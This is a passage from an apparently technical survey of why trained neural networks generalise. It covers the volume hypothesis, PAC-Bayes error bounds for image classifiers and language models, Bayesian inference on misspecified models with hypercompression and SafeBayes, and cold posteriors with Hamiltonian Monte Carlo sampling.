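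For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000, or nearly 12 orders of magnitude for each weight. The volume hypothesis is about how the volumes of different solutions compare. Any particular trained network would have a minute volume, so this estimate alone is not evidence against the hypothesis.

The estimate is also rough. The basic method picks random directions, measures how far the region extends in each, and converts the distances to a volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends a distance of 1 from its center along half of its axes and 100 along the others. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, but in nearly every random direction its edge is only about 1.4 from the center, so the method underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling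 flat directions more often, using quantities that Adam already computes. They say it remains unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

They also "poisoned" an image network with 3.4 million weights by rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss, but it generalised worse than an ordinary network and had a smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

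Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, made a harder comparison, using extra images with correct labels. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, and it generalises far better than a network trained on those 600 alone. But when Fan and colleagues measured volumes using the training loss on the 600 images, the better network occupied a much smaller region. Training on 600 images therefore led to the larger region, as the volume hypothesis predicts, even though the network there generalised worse. A Bayesian with 600 images would also give the better solution little posterior weight until more data ruled out the alternatives.

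The pattern did not hold on a spiral task or on modular arithmetic, where the networks that training found had smaller volumes than networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar test accuracy could together outweigh a few large ones. Measuring one region at a time can't show whether this is true, because it doesn't count the regions.

Scherlis and Belrose don't believe the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, partly because uneven batch noise distorts the distribution of weights within any one region. They prefer a "basin" version, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the basin around it, but the weights inside the region can have any distribution.

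This weaker claim depends heavily on what counts as a basin. Scherlis and Belrose describe a basin as all the weights from which training flows to the low-loss region. For gradient descent without noise, this makes the claim true almost by definition, because the starting point alone determines where a run ends. The claim is also no longer about the posterior, which counts only the weights that already fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the prior probability of the starting weights that lead to a given trained behaviour, which would be almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it. Comparing this probability with the behaviour's local volume would test whether SGD favours large regions in networks too big for guess-and-check.

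## PAC-Bayes error bounds computed for trained networks

Counting how often SGD reaches each function soon takes too much computation, and so does random search. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead gives an upper bound on a learner's error rate on new data, using only quantities we can estimate from the training set. The learner doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule, and none of its hypotheses has to be true.

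### The theorem

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two distributions over hypotheses. The prior P can be any distribution that we fix before seeing the training data. The posterior Q can be any distribution that we choose afterwards, whether or not it comes from Bayes' rule. Each prediction uses a hypothesis drawn at random from Q. Write t for the average training error of these hypotheses and e for their average error on new data. With m independent training examples, the following holds for every Q at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

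kl(t, e) ≤ (KL(Q, P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The left side is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability e, so it is small only when the two errors are close. KL(Q, P) measures how far the data have moved the learner from its prior. The true error is therefore close to the training error unless the learner has moved far from its prior relative to the number of examples. David McAllester proved the first such theorem in 1999, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger later tightened it to this form. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applied it to networks with far more weights than examples. The bound applies to single draws from Q, while second-order bounds for ensembles apply to averaged predictions.

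Suppose we have 60,000 examples, no training errors, a KL term of 5,000 nats and 95 per cent confidence. The right side is

(5,000 + ln(60,000/0.05)) / 59,999 = 5,014 / 59,999 = 0.0836

When the training error t is 0, the left side is −ln(1 − e), so e is at most 1 − exp(−0.0836), or 8.0 per cent. If t were 3 per cent, the same KL term would give a bound of about 15.4 per cent.

The theorem holds for any source of data, so misspecification doesn't invalidate it. A fixed hypothesis has the same probability of error on each independent example, so its training error is probably close to its true error even if the hypothesis is false. The KL term accounts for choosing hypotheses after seeing the data. The theorem does require new data to come from the same source as the training examples.

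### The distribution that minimises the bound

Because the theorem covers every Q, we can look for the one with the best guarantee. A simpler version makes this easy. For a loss between 0 and 1, and a number λ that we fix in advance, every Q satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + (KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ + λ/(8m)

where both losses are averages over Q. (A wider but finite range of losses only enlarges the last term.) Only the training loss and KL(Q, P)/λ depend on Q. Write L(h) for the training loss of hypothesis h, and define the Gibbs posterior as

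G(h) = P(h) exp(−λL(h)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q, G) = KL(Q, P) + λ × (training loss of Q) + ln Z

The part of the bound that depends on Q is therefore (KL(Q, G) − ln Z)/λ. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the Gibbs posterior G minimises the bound.

If L is the average log-loss, exp(−λL(h)) is the likelihood raised to the power λ/m, so G is a tempered posterior, and it equals the ordinary posterior when λ = m. If L is instead the fraction of examples misclassified, each error multiplies a hypothesis's weight by exp(−λ/m). If some hypotheses fit the training data perfectly, then as λ grows, G approaches the posterior over those hypotheses, which is the distribution that guess-and-check samples from.

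The Gibbs posterior also does nearly as well as the best-in-class predictor h*. One possible Q always returns h*, and its KL term is ln(1/P(h*)). Since G has a bound at least as good, and the training loss of h* is probably close to its true loss, with probability at least 1 − 2δ we have

true loss of G ≤ true loss of h* + (ln(1/P(h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / λ + λ/(8m) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

If λ grows like √m, all the extra terms shrink like 1/√m. Suppose the prior weight of h* is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and δ is 0.05. With 60,000 examples and λ = 49,000, a draw from G has an expected loss within 0.21 of the best in class. With 6 million examples and λ = 490,000, it is within 0.021. The power λ/m falls from 0.82 to 0.08, so each example gets less weight as the data accumulate. With λ = m, which gives the ordinary posterior, the third term stays at 1/8, so we can't conclude from this argument that the ordinary posterior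 approaches the best in class.

This guarantee applies to an idealised learner that samples G, and the evidence from batch noise and repeated training doesn't show that SGD samples G. For SGD, the theorem bounds the gap between training error and test error, not the distance to the best predictor. A network stuck at 30 per cent training error could be guaranteed a test error of at most 35 per cent even if another setting of its weights would err only 1 per cent of the time.

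### Randomised networks and perfect fits

As with the mixture bound, a continuous prior over weights makes the KL term infinite for any single network, so Dziugaite and Roy randomised the network. They took networks that SGD had trained to separate 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and replaced each weight with a Gaussian around its trained value. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the Gaussians to minimise the bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, which the theorem allows because those weights don't depend on the data.

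For a network with 471,000 weights, the bound was 16.1 per cent, while the test error was about 3.4 per cent for the randomised network and 1.8 per cent for the original SGD network. For a network with 2.4 million weights, the bound was 22.3 per cent and the test errors were 3.5 and 1.5 per cent respectively. On random labels, the KL term rose from about 5,000 nats to 201,000 and the bound exceeded 100 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy took this as evidence that SGD solutions on real labels lie near large regions of low training error, in line with the volume hypothesis.

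Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced the prior over weights with the prior over functions in 2018. If Q is the posterior over perfect fits, the KL term simplifies to ln(1/P(fit)), where P(fit) is the chance that a random network fits the whole training set. They estimated P(fit) with a Gaussian process for networks trained on 10,000 images in two classes:

| Images | Test error of convolutional network | Bound |
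|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 32.0% | 48.5% |

The bounds rank the tasks correctly, although guessing would already achieve 50 per cent error. The MNIST figure implies that a random network has about one chance in 10⁶²⁰ of labelling all the training images correctly, compared with one in 10³⁰¹⁰ for coin flips.

To apply the bound to SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the perfect fits nearly uniformly. The bound can tolerate large departures from this. For any Q that contains only perfect fits,

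KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, posterior) + ln(1/P(fit))

If no function were more than ten times as likely under SGD as under the posterior, using SGD would add at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to a term of about 1,400 nats for MNIST. Experiments with repeated training found agreement to about this degree, but they compared only the labels on 100 test images. The theorem depends on differences across all possible inputs, where the extra term could be much larger.

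### Counting guesses

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar bound for guess-and-check by treating it as a search through a finite class. A hypothesis with true error above ε fits N independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). If we fix k hypotheses before seeing the data, the chance that any of the bad ones fits is at most k e^(−εN). So about ln(k)/ε examples, plus a small term for confidence, are enough to rule out all the bad ones.

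Guess-and-check seems to have an unlimited class, but we can imagine writing down its random draws before the data arrive. If each draw computes the target function with probability p, the search usually ends within about 1/p draws, so k is about 1/p. The cost is the logarithm of one over the probability of a successful guess:

N > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

With N = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and ln(1/p) = 5,000, the error is below 8.4 per cent, close to the earlier 8.0 per cent. This bound holds with high probability for a single draw from the posterior, while the PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error over draws.

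Buzaglo and colleagues then showed that p can be fairly large for a wide network if a narrow "teacher" network computes the target. Suppose every weight is −1, 0 or 1, the input has 784 pixels, and the teacher has ten hidden units. A random network with 1,000 hidden units computes the same function if ten of its units have the same weights as the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. This fixes 784 × 10 + 1,000 = 8,840 weights, so ln(1/p) is at most 8,840 × ln 3, or about 9,700 nats. With 60,000 examples, the error is below about 16 per cent, although the wide network has 785,000 weights. Doubling its width raises the bound only to 18 per cent.

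The result assumes that a narrow teacher exists, and we don't know how narrow one could be for photographs or text. The teacher needn't be perfect, because the argument extends to a search that stops once the training error is below a threshold. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, studied a "naive algorithm" that Pakman and colleagues describe as equivalent to guess-and-check, and concluded that simplicity bias and good generalisation don't depend on the optimiser. The counting argument shows that random search can generalise, but it doesn't cover SGD, which was more accurate than guess-and-check in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

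### Compressed networks

Compression lets us bound the error of a single network without randomising it. If the prior favours short descriptions, a network that we can describe in C bits has a KL term of about C × ln 2 nats. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used this idea for ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The bound on the error was 96.5 per cent, barely better than the 99.9 per cent error of random guessing.

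Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further. They let training move the weights only within a small random subspace, then rounded the few remaining coordinates and encoded them efficiently. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes and had an error bound of 11.6 per cent on the ten-class task. Inverting the theorem suggests this network mislabelled roughly 4 per cent of its training images. The bound was 93.5 per cent for ImageNet and 58.2 per cent for CIFAR-10, on which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues' unregularised network had a test error of about 14 per cent.

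Much tighter bounds are possible if we train on part of the data, centre the prior on the resulting weights, and compute the bound on the rest of the data. This gave error bounds of 1.4 per cent for MNIST, 16.6 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 40.9 per cent for ImageNet. But Lotfi and colleagues found that nearly all the learning happened while fitting the prior. The bound was little more than an error estimate on held-out data. Such an estimate shows that a network generalises but doesn't explain why.

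Lotfi and colleagues also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set. Their best error bounds were 11.55 per cent for SGD and 11.20 per cent for full-batch gradient descent on MNIST, and 74.7 and 75.3 per cent respectively on CIFAR-10, with a larger network. They concluded that SGD's biases are not necessary for understanding why networks generalise. But these bounds are too loose to reveal differences of a few percentage points in actual accuracy.

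### Language models

Language models pose two further problems, because their log-loss has no upper limit and the tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing each prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, and treated whole documents as the independent examples. They computed the first useful bounds for language models, using GPT-2 (124 million weights) compressed in two ways, separately and together. The figures are in bits per token, and uniform guessing scores 15.62.

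| Version of GPT-2 | Bound | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Low-rank updates only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Uncompressed | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The bounds rank the compressed models correctly, but the best model has a bound far worse than guessing.

Text contains many more tokens than documents, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to compute bounds from individual tokens. It compares the loss on each actual token with the expected loss if that token were drawn again after the same preceding text. Given that text, each difference has mean zero, so the differences tend to cancel even though tokens are not independent. With 1.2 trillion tokens, mild compression was enough to give bounds below the 14.97 bits per token of guessing.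 For Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at two bits per weight, the bound was 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights and 6.39 with 70 billion. The larger model fitted the text better, but its longer description raised the bound by more than the better fit lowered it. These bounds cover only new continuations of contexts in the data used to compute them.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the main term so that it grows in proportion to the description length per token instead of its square root. In the paper's typical case, a model has one weight for every 20 training tokens and three bits per weight, which gives about 0.1 nats of description per token. The bound on the test loss is then about 1.8 nats above the training loss. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the test loss is at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for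 guessing. The actual gap is usually very small, so the bound is still loose. On Pythia, a family of open models, the bound improved with scale, but its largest part, the description length per token multiplied by the loss from guessing, stayed constant when the number of bits per weight was fixed.

Finzi and colleagues also split a model's test loss into the irreducible randomness of text, the amount by which the training loss exceeds that randomness, and the gap between training and test loss. Their bound limits only this gap. It would be the same for a model whose training had missed much better weights, if the training loss and the other terms in the bound matched.

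*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) bounds the expected gap by the mutual information between the training data and the weights, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The theorem covers sequences in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. To compute the bound for a real language model, we would have to estimate that mutual information and assume that text has this limited dependence.

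### Does the bound explain the original network?

Most of these bounds apply to a modified network, not the one SGD produced. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that many earlier PAC-Bayes bounds hold only for randomised networks, and that the language-model bounds need quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits) or other compression.

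One objection to randomised networks is that a low average error over Q is compatible with a high error for the SGD network at its centre, because any single weight setting has zero probability under Q. Dziugaite and Roy's original networks did better than the randomised ones on held-out images, but the theorem doesn't imply this. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that their results concern randomised networks and that extending them to the originals may require additional structure.

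Compression can change a network much more. The compressed GPT-2 lost 6.2 bits per token relative to the uncompressed model, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. A guarantee for the compressed model can't explain abilities that only the uncompressed model has. This objection applies less to the LLaMA2 bounds, because the compressed models still write good text.

For classifiers, the original network's error is at most the compressed network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree, which we can measure on fresh, unlabelled inputs. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues left open whether the performance of compressed models could bound that of uncompressed ones. They also did not claim that networks must be compressible to generalise, so a loose bound may reflect a poor compression method rather than a poor network.

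## Bayesian updating on a wrong model

Even if SGD sampled the Bayesian posterior exactly, it might not predict well, because the posterior can fail to settle on the best hypothesis when every hypothesis in the class is false. In the two-coin example, the Bayesian did settle on the better coin, but this doesn't always happen with larger classes.

### Settling on the closest member

In a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior usually concentrates on the best-in-class predictor, the member with the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Berk proved a version of this in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that with enough data the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting parameters, with a width that shrinks like 1/√N for N examples. They assume that the KL divergence has a single lowest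 point and curves upwards from it in every direction, that the prior gives weight to the area around that point, and that the data can distinguish the best member from distant ones.

The posterior has the right centre but generally the wrong width. As in the analysis of batch noise, let A be the curvature of the loss and C the variance of its gradient across examples. The posterior variance is 1/(NA), but the variance of the best fit across fresh datasets is C/(NA²), which statisticians call the sandwich formula because C sits between two copies of 1/A. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The posterior's 95 per cent interval extends 1.96/√N either side of the sample mean. This interval contains the true mean in only 67 per cent of datasets if the data have variance 4, 16 per cent if they have variance 100, and 99.99 per cent if they have variance 0.25. More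 data doesn't help, because the interval and the error shrink at the same rate.

### Fifty points on the right line

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that the centre can be wrong too, at least for a long time. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. After heads, the input x was a random number between −1 and 1, and the target y was pure noise around zero. After tails, the point was exactly (0, 0). The model consisted of polynomials of degree 0 to 50 with Gaussian noise, and its only false assumption was that the amount of noise is the same at every x.

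The best member of the model class is the flat line y = 0, with noise variance equal to the average of the variances in the two halves. It has the lowest KL divergence and the lowest squared error, and the prior favoured it, with more than half its weight on polynomials of degree 0. Yet as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to polynomials of increasingly high degree. With 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the posterior average curve had clear spurious wiggles, though smaller than those of plain least squares.

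Two changes removed the wiggles. One was raising the likelihood to a power of about 0.4, which gives the data less weight. The other was deleting the points at (0, 0), even though they lie exactly on the line the Bayesian should have found.

The main experiment used random inputs instead of polynomials. The target depended on 4 of 50 inputs, and half of the points were again zero in every coordinate. According to Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material*, the Bayesian's squared error was about three times that of the best member of the class until the Bayesian had seen about 100 points. It was also overconfident about its accuracy. With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, it took much longer to recover. When the noise was equal everywhere, the extra inputs made no difference.

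This suggests that with infinitely many inputs the Bayesian would never recover, but Grünwald and van Ommen didn't prove it. They describe their data as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks if the easy points have a little noise. They report that de Heide also found standard Bayes overfitting in the same way on real data, for temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

### Hypercompression

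To see what goes wrong, simplify the problem. Let the noise variance be 1 away from x = 0, so that the best member is the flat line with noise variance 1/2. Now take two curves that both pass through (0, 0) but sit at heights 1.5 and −0.5 everywhere else, each with noise variance 1/4. (High-degree polynomials can roughly imitate such shapes.) Suppose the posterior gives each curve half the weight. The expected losses, with log-loss in nats, are

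| Predictor | Log-loss at x = 0 | Log-loss elsewhere | Average log-loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 0.57 | 1.57 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Curve at 1.5 | 0.23 | 6.73 | 3.48 | 1.63 |
| Curve at −0.5 | 0.23 | 2.73 | 1.48 | 0.63 |
| Mixture of the two curves | 0.23 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Each curve has a much higher log-loss than the flat line, but their mixture has a lower one. The curves meet at x = 0 and differ elsewhere, so the mixture's forecasts are narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere. The true noise has this pattern, which no single member can express. But the mixture's average prediction away from x = 0 is 0.5 instead of 0, so its squared error is 25 per cent higher than the flat line's.

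Grünwald and van Ommen call it hypercompression when the mixture's total log-loss on the data is lower than that of the best member. (A lower log-loss means that the data can be compressed into fewer bits.) It also explains why the posterior prefers complicated polynomials. The posterior weight of a degree depends on the probability that the polynomials of that degree, averaged over their prior, gave to the data. This probability is the product of the mixture's successive forecasts:

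P(data | degree) = P(y₁ | degree) × P(y₂ | y₁, degree) × …

A polynomial degree gains weight when its mixture forecasts well, even if every individual polynomial in the mixture forecasts poorly. With enough data, the polynomials in the mixture agree everywhere and the mixture loses its advantage. This takes longer when there are more input variables.

None of this contradicts the mixture's log-loss bound. The bound limits how much worse than the best member the mixture can do in total, and here the mixture does better. What fails is the step from log-loss to squared error. For an individual member with noise variance σ²,

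expected log-loss = expected squared error / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

so the member with the lowest log-loss also has the lowest squared error. A mixture isn't a member, so the formula doesn't apply to it. If log-loss is all we care about, as in data compression, the Supplementary Material concedes that standard Bayes is fine.

Hypercompression is also a sign that the model is wrong. If the data came from a member h, mixture(x)/h(x) would average 1 over all datasets x, so the mixture could beat h by K nats with probability at most e^(−K). In one run of the main experiment, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best member after about 90 points. If the model were right, the probability of this would be below 10⁻¹³.

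Even if SGD samples the posterior, one trained network is only one draw from it. In the table, a random draw has an average log-loss of 2.48, far worse than the mixture or the flat line. A deep ensemble that matched the posterior would get the mixture's good log-loss and its bad squared error.

### A proof for classifiers

Ten years earlier, Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that a Bayesian can stay worse than the best classifier no matter how much data it sees. Their Bayesian considers infinitely many classifiers and assumes that each one makes errors at the same rate on every kind of input. As in the regression, this assumption is false, because some examples are harder than others.

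Suppose 40 per cent of examples are hard, and on those every classifier is right half the time. On the other 60 per cent, the best classifier is always right, while all the others make the same mistake 9 per cent of the time. The best classifier then has an error rate of 20 per cent and the others 25.4 per cent.

Suppose the Bayesian has seen N examples, of which about 0.4N are hard. Roughly one in 2^(0.4N) of the bad classifiers will have been right on all the hard ones by chance. Because the prior falls off slowly along the list of classifiers, the first of these lucky classifiers has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.4N), which takes 0.4 bits per example to encode. It errs on only 5.4 per cent of the training set, and encoding those errors takes another 0.30 bits per example, for a total of 0.70 bits. The best classifier's prior weight adds almost nothing, but encoding its errors on 20 per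 cent of the examples takes 0.72 bits per example. The Bayesian therefore favours the lucky classifier, by a margin that grows with N. That classifier will make errors on new hard examples, but by then another lucky classifier will have replaced it.

Another rule avoids the trap. It picks the classifier with the lowest value of

training error + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln N) / (2N))

For large N, this is about 0.43 for the lucky classifier and 0.20 for the best one. Grünwald and Langford prove that the rule approaches the best classifier's error on any data source. The PAC-Bayes argument could not prove that the ordinary posterior approaches the best in class, because one term stayed constant as the data grew, and in this example the ordinary posterior does not approach it.

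Grünwald and Langford also bound how often the Bayesian classifier can err. When it makes a mistake, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log-loss on that example is at least one bit. The mixture bound limits the total log-loss, and therefore the number of mistakes. If the best classifier errs 1 per cent of the time, the Bayesian's error rate, averaged over a long sequence, is at most about 8 per cent.

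The example needs an infinite class and a slowly falling prior, and Grünwald and Langford say a less naive prior might avoid the problem. For a finite class, they expect the problem only while the number of examples is smaller than about the logarithm of the number of classifiers. This is less reassuring for neural networks, which can fit any labelling of their training sets.

### Trusting the data less

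The commonest repair is a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w. (Statisticians often call w a learning rate, but it has nothing to do with the step size of SGD.) A power below 1 can help because it can turn a wrong model into a right one. For each hypothesis, define new probabilities

true probability × (hypothesis's probability / best member's probability)^w

For the best member, the ratio is 1, so its new probabilities are the true ones. The ordinary posterior computed from the new probabilities is the same as the tempered posterior computed from the old ones, because the factors that don't depend on the hypothesis cancel. The new class contains the truth, so the guarantees for correct models apply, as long as no hypothesis's new probabilities add up to more than 1.

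We can check this condition for the two coins. The true coin is fair and the best member is the 0.6 coin, so the new probabilities of the 0.3 coin add up to

0.5 × (0.3/0.6)^w + 0.5 × (0.7/0.4)^w

At w = 1, the sum is 1.125. It exceeds 1 because mixing a little of the 0.3 coin into the 0.6 coin brings the mixture closer to the fair coin. The sum falls to 1 at w ≈ 0.34 and stays below 1 for smaller positive powers. When the sum is below 1, we can assign the remainder to an outcome that never occurs.

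We can't calculate this critical power, because it depends on the truth. Choosing the power w in the usual Bayesian way, by maximising the probability of the data, fails because hypercompression makes that probability highest at powers near 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, tries a range of powers from 1 down to 1/256. For each power, it goes through the data in order, forms the tempered posterior from the past examples, and records the average log-loss of random draws from it on the next example. It then picks the power with the lowest total loss. In the earlier table, this score would be 2.48 for the two curves and 1.07 for the flat line, so the mixture would no longer look better.

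In the regression experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data with the wrong model as with a correct one, roughly as we would expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment and better in another, where the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. The proof that SafeBayes works covers only the case where the ratio between the probabilities given by any two members of the model class has an upper limit and the learner averages its posteriors over time. Shuffling the data can also change the power that SafeBayes picks.

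Tempering can't correct every error in the posterior's width, because raising the likelihood to a power w divides the posterior variance by w in every direction. If a model assumes variance 1 for two coordinates whose true variances are 4 and 0.25, the first needs a power of 1/4 and the second a power of 4. Jewson reviews alternatives that adjust the shape of the likelihood so that the posterior variance matches the sandwich formula in every direction.

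### Changing the loss

Tempering also doesn't change the target, which is still the member of the model class with the lowest expected log-loss. That may be the wrong target. Under a Gaussian model, the best member is centered on the mean of the data, which is 10 if 99 observations are 0 and one is 1,000.

Jewson credits Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) with the clearest account of what a posterior means when the model is false. In their account, the posterior is the distribution over parameters that minimises

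average loss on the data + KL divergence from the prior

where the loss is the total log-loss. This is the same trade-off that made the Gibbs posterior the minimiser of a PAC-Bayes bound. Nothing in it requires the hypotheses to be probability models, so we can substitute another loss. With absolute error, for example, the posterior concentrates on the median, which is 0 in the example above.

The drawback is that a loss has no natural scale. Measuring the error in centimetres instead of metres multiplies an absolute loss by 100, which leaves the best parameter unchanged but makes the posterior much narrower. We therefore need a power again, this time to set the scale. Jewson lists several ways to choose it, such as making the posterior's intervals contain the target as often as they should under repeated sampling.

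Miller and Dunson's coarsening gives another reason to raise the likelihood to a power. A standard posterior conditions on exactly the observed data, while a coarsened posterior conditions only on the data being close to those observed. Using a power of the likelihood approximates the coarsened posterior. Several members of the class could have generated data close to those observed, so a coarsened posterior does not concentrate on one member, however much data there is.

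### Does the power matter?

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that tempering makes almost no difference to predictions once the tempered posterior has concentrated, even if the model is wrong. For a Gaussian model with variance 1, an unknown mean, a flat prior and the likelihood raised to the power w, the forecast after N observations has variance 1 + 1/(wN). With 1,000 observations, that is 1.001 at w = 1 and 1.01 at w = 0.1. If the data really have variance 4, both forecasts are far too narrow, and no moderate power will widen them enough. McLatchie and colleagues argue that choosing w to improve predictions is an ill-defined problem in large samples, because a wide range of powers predict about equally well.

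This is compatible with the polynomial experiment, where the posterior had not yet concentrated on the best member. McLatchie and colleagues accept that tempering can help in small samples, and found cases with 100 coin tosses in which the power still mattered. They prove that the benefit disappears as the sample grows, but for a class as large as the polynomials this may take a very large sample.

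The theorem also excludes powers that shrink as fast as 1/N, which some popular methods choose. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulated a regression with three inputs and fitted a model that left out the most important one. With up to 5,000 examples, SafeBayes and ordinary cross-validation on squared error chose a roughly constant power. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the averaged forecast by log-loss, chose a power of about 1/N. In some settings, other methods chose an infinite power in a fraction of the runs, which ignores the prior altogether.

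A power of 1/N makes 5,000 examples count as one. The missing input probably explains the choice of such a small power. Leaving that input out doubles the real noise variance from 1 to 2, but the model fixes the noise variance at 1, so only a wide posterior can widen the forecasts. With the prior that Ray and colleagues used, a power of 1/N adds about 1 to the forecast variance on average, which makes up the shortfall. But it also shrinks the estimated coefficients halfway to zero, so a true coefficient of −0.5 would come out at about −0.25. As in hypercompression, the averaged forecast gets a better log-loss while the parameter estimates get worse.

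Ray and colleagues proved that the posterior concentrates around the best fit in the usual Gaussian shape only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/N. They also proved that the posterior mean is as good an estimate as the best fit only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. With a million examples, these thresholds are around 0.000001 and 0.001.

These thresholds are for models with a fixed number of parameters and a single best setting, but a neural network has many equally good settings. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet their own assumptions either. We therefore can't use the theory to determine which power, if any, suits a network, and researchers studying "cold" posteriors, with powers above 1, have had to sample network posteriors directly.

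## Sampled network posteriors compared with SGD and ensembles

Guess-and-check draws from the exact posterior, but it is practical only with a few dozen examples. For a practical network, we have to run a long simulation of noisy motion through weight space. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, did this for a 20-layer image network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network that judged whether IMDB film reviews were positive. For both, the Bayesian model average predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD.

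### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues then lowered the temperature T of the posterior below 1. At T = 0.1, every training example counts ten times, and a Gaussian prior has a tenth of its variance at T = 1. The ResNet-20's accuracy and log-loss both improved markedly below T = 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average was better than the SGD network, which scored 92.2 per cent. The best temperatures for the film reviews were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They call this improvement at low temperatures the cold posterior effect. They also found low temperatures in many earlier papers, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian network that worked well at T = 1.

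The advantage of low temperatures could have come from errors in the sampler, which used batches and finite steps. But on small networks with artificial data drawn from the prior, where T = 1 must be best on average, the sampler agreed with a more exact method and did best at T = 1. On the real tasks, low temperatures stayed best at every batch size. The prior seemed a more likely cause. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random weights from it, a typical ResNet-20 gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's variance did not remove the advantage of low temperatures, which grew as they made networks wider or deeper.

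### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used that more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), on versions of the same two networks. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape. The height C(w) of the landscape is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, up to a constant. Each round has three steps:

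1. Give the particle a random momentum m, drawn from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion for a fixed time in small steps, using gradients from the full training set.
3. Compute the change in energy, C(w) + |m|²/2. Keep the new weights with probability min(1, e^(−change)), and otherwise stay at the old ones.

Exact Hamiltonian motion would conserve energy, so the final accept-or-reject step in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only corrects for the error from a finite step size. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) leaves out this correction and also has noise from computing gradients on minibatches.

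The momentum lets the weights travel far in each round. If the posterior for one weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the motion from a starting weight w₀ is

w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + αm sin(t/α)

After a time πα/2, the cosine is 0 and the weight is αm, a fresh draw independent of where the particle started. Izmailov and colleagues used this travel time, setting α to the prior's standard deviation because most weights had about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 gradients over the whole training set. Larger steps would have needed fewer gradients, but steps 50 times as large lowered the average acceptance probability from 72 to 12.5 per cent.

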